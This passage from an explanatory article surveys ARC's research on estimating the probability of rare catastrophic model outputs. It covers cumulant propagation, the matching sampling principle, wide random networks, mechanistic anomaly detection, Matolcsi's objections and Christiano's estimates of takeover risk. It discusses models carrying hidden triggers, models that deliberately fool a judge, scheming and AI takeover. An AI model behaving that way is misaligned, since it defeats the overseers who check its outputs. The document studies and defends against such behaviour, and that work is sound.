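ARC is still more interested in activation extrapolation, although importance sampling performed better. Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, so training a model to lower its estimate amounts to adversarial training and misses the same failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the function as random gives an easy estimate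 of that hash's probability, about 1 in $2^{256}$. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that latent adversarial training also avoids the search for inputs.

The experiments don't test this advantage, because searching for inputs worked well in them. They also study single tokens, which a developer could simply block, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve a long sequence of actions.

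### Passing a distribution through the layers

The method that recombines activations still runs the model on samples. A more ambitious estimator starts from a formula for the input distribution and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running the model.

For example, the two-neuron network from the section on proofs calculates $h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, and adds them to get $y$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ now be independent, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

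1. The difference $x_1-x_2$ has mean 0 and variance 2.
2. ReLU turns the negative half of this distribution into zeros, so $h_1$ has mean $1/\sqrt{\pi}\approx0.56$. By symmetry, so does $h_2$.
3. The mean of $y$ is therefore $2/\sqrt{\pi}\approx1.13$, which is exactly right.
4. At least one of the two neurons is always 0, which gives them a covariance of $-1/\pi$. Including it, the variance of $y$ is $2-4/\pi\approx0.73$. Without it, the answer would be 1.36.

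An estimator can get the mean and variance exactly right and still badly underestimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose the catastrophe is $y>5$. A bell curve with the right mean and variance gives it a probability of about 3 in a million. The true probability is about 4 in 10,000, roughly 150 times as high, because the distribution of $y$ is lopsided.

The remedy is to keep more statistics, called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how the distribution departs from one. Keeping these higher orders improves the estimate but takes more computation, since a layer of $n$ neurons has about $n^K$ cumulants of order $K$.

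Estimating layer by layer has another weakness, which ARC illustrates with a network that repeats a calculation. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$ and passes on both $x$ and the answer. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. But an estimator that can't work out the structure of $h$ treats the first answer as a coin toss unrelated to $x$, so it puts the chance of agreement at 50 per cent. To get the right answer, it needs the information that both layers do the same calculation. Partly because of this weakness, ARC called the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed in 2024.

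### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC set itself the standard that an estimator given the right information about a network's structure should do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

Write $M_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$ that includes the judge, and let its input $x$ be a string of random bits. (A generator inside the network can turn the bits into realistic inputs.) In ARC's first version, every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$, about as long as the weights at most. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator must meet three conditions:

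- It runs in time $O\big(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\big)$, which is the time that $1/\varepsilon^2$ sampled runs would take.
- Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$, the expected squared error from that many samples.
- It is mechanistic.

If the estimator didn't have to be mechanistic, sampling would be enough, at least on average. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a crude analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because it has found no structural reason why the other inputs should behave like those 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC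 expects that there is a short explanation why, and $\pi$ should contain it.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that a departure from a simple prediction must have a cause if it is too large to be chance. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49 per cent of inputs when a simple analysis predicts 50 per cent. The cause may be that only ten of the bits affect the output, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation can identify those ten bits, and the estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time to try only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle requires it only to match sampling.

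The first version has a loophole. The explanation could simply state the average output, and the estimator could copy it. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, a random context $c$, and requires accuracy on average over contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

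A short explanation has no room for a separate answer to every context.

Developers can only use an explanation if they can find it. In the "train and explain" version, every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that takes about as long. The explaining algorithm is given the same random choices and builds up the explanation while training builds up the network. This might double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

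An estimator that only matched the accuracy of sampling would not be good enough for rare catastrophes. If the true probability is $p$, the variance is about $p$, so the principle allows an error of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{p}$. With 10,000 runs' worth of computation and $p=10^{-12}$, that error is $10^{-8}$, ten thousand times the true probability. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will be much more accurate than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. The accuracy in the "train and explain" version is also an average over training runs, so the estimator could still be badly wrong about the network from a particular run.

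### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did better than sampling on one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 experiments.) The networks are fully connected, with $n$ neurons in each layer, random weights, and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Random weights contain no learned structure, so the estimator doesn't need an explanation of what the network has learned.

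The estimator passes cumulants up to order $K$ through the layers, with some corrections for cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. Its average squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the network's width $n$ grows. To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, both sampling and the basic estimator take time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Storing the cumulants more compactly reduces this to order $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided the target error is small enough. The proofs hold for sufficiently wide networks with a fixed number of layers. They assume polynomial activation functions, though the experiments mostly used ReLU.

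At a width of 256, the estimator beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on minor steps that add little to that count.

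To test the estimator on rare events, which matter most here, the researchers changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it checked whether a value exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, the estimator had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities of around 2 in a million, for which sampling would usually give an estimate of zero. The estimator still outperformed every other method they tried at probabilities down to about 2 in 100 million.

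They also used the estimates for training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradient descent on the calculated error and no sampled inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

In a wide random network the neurons are only weakly correlated, so a few orders of cumulants are enough. But training a language model creates strong correlations among particular neurons, and a hidden trigger would be one such correlation. Language models are also much deeper, and nobody can write down a formula for the text they receive. Wu and colleagues list trained, narrow and very deep networks as open problems. For trained networks, they suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that the present method could handle.

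In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers has since described how ARC hopes to achieve this. Software would monitor training, detect structure as it forms, and then turn it into advice for the estimator. He adds that earlier public accounts leave out much of what is now central to the work.

This approach is still a plan. In 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that it would be a huge milestone to explain the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One commenter claimed to have calculated these networks' accuracy exactly from their weights, but the code is private.

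### Outputs that pass for an unusual reason

Even a perfect estimate of $\mathbb{E}[C(M(x))]$ would measure only the catastrophes that the judge recognises. ARC plans to catch the others with mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks at why an output passed the judge.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to the diamond in the vault. The cameras can show the same image after a theft, but the network's prediction of that image would then have a different cause. If researchers could explain why the cameras show a diamond in the training data, they could flag any case that the explanation doesn't cover.

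Let $A(x)$ be 1 if the judge passed the output for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. The developer then trains the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big].$$

An output now avoids the penalty only if it passes the judge for the usual reason. ARC assumes the judge is good enough that the model can fool it only by deliberately working out how. The method needs this assumption because a model that fooled the judge by accident might not use any unusual mechanism.

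Existing versions use statistics of a network's activity instead of full explanations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

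### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. His main worry is about finding the explanations. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing else inside the network explains this. An explanation must therefore include such facts as assumptions. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" is also an assumption, the explanation can't reveal deception.

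It isn't clear how deep an explanation of the model should go. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never find the reasons for the model's good behaviour.

Mark Xu of ARC replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. By reducing its error, a network learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule, without being told. Xu suggested that a search for explanations, run in parallel with training, might sort them in the same way. Matolcsi objected that training only has to produce good performance, whereas the search must reliably explain scheming even where doing so does not improve performance. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, at first thought that a good theory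 of explanations would be useful even without an answer to this problem, but later agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC has changed its aim. It now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about data from outside. For example, an estimator should calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning more accurately than one could by playing a batch of games. Among facts about the data, it should prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search would continue for a simpler underlying fact. This aim is clearer than the position Matolcsi criticised, but also more ambitious. Christiano concedes that ARC can't test the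 part about outside data until it can explain networks in closed settings.

Anomaly detection also has the problem of separating harmful anomalies from harmless ones, one of the obstacles to the plan in Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. Suppose the vault's owner installs new cameras. The diamond now appears on screen through a mechanism that the old explanation doesn't cover, so the detector raises an alarm although nothing is wrong. If the developer widens the explanation until such alarms stop, the new explanation may also cover a theft. Hilton named these false positives among the objections that troubled him most.

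In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi doubts that anyone could reliably estimate the probabilities ARC wants. His example is the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". He argues that this could happen in too many unlikely ways to add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there.

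He also thinks some triggers are too rare for the method to handle, even if it works. A distribution that generates numbers at random would hardly ever produce the factors of RSA-2048. A model certain to turn harmful on seeing them would therefore add almost nothing to the estimate, and the training signal would be too small to distinguish from noise.

ARC accepts this and says that the adversary must be able to use distributions that nobody can sample from, such as one in which the factors appear. It also wants the estimator to predict future inputs as well as the system does, so that if the system predicts that the factors will be published one day, the estimate reflects this. Matolcsi replies that finding out a system's hidden predictions is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. He knew of no proposed solution, and Hilton listed this objection too among the most serious.

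### Christiano's return to ARC

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses that there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Training that penalises bad behaviour may produce systems that try harder to avoid the penalty instead of behaving well, and monitoring fails once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

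A commenter objected that current methods don't align even current systems, so it makes no sense to ask whether they will scale. Christiano answered that existing systems won't take over, and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. He added that a takeover could still happen in the other 70 to 80 per cent of cases if developers apply the methods badly.

ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that gradient descent could do both, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

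Christiano expects that a successful estimator would let people answer questions such as "What's the chance that this incident would look horribly wrong if I investigated it?", and that the estimated probability would rise sharply when the model began an attempt to take over. The estimator would not produce a readable account of the model's aims. He admits that it could also miss a takeover so well hidden that no investigation would reveal it.

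He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of a takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
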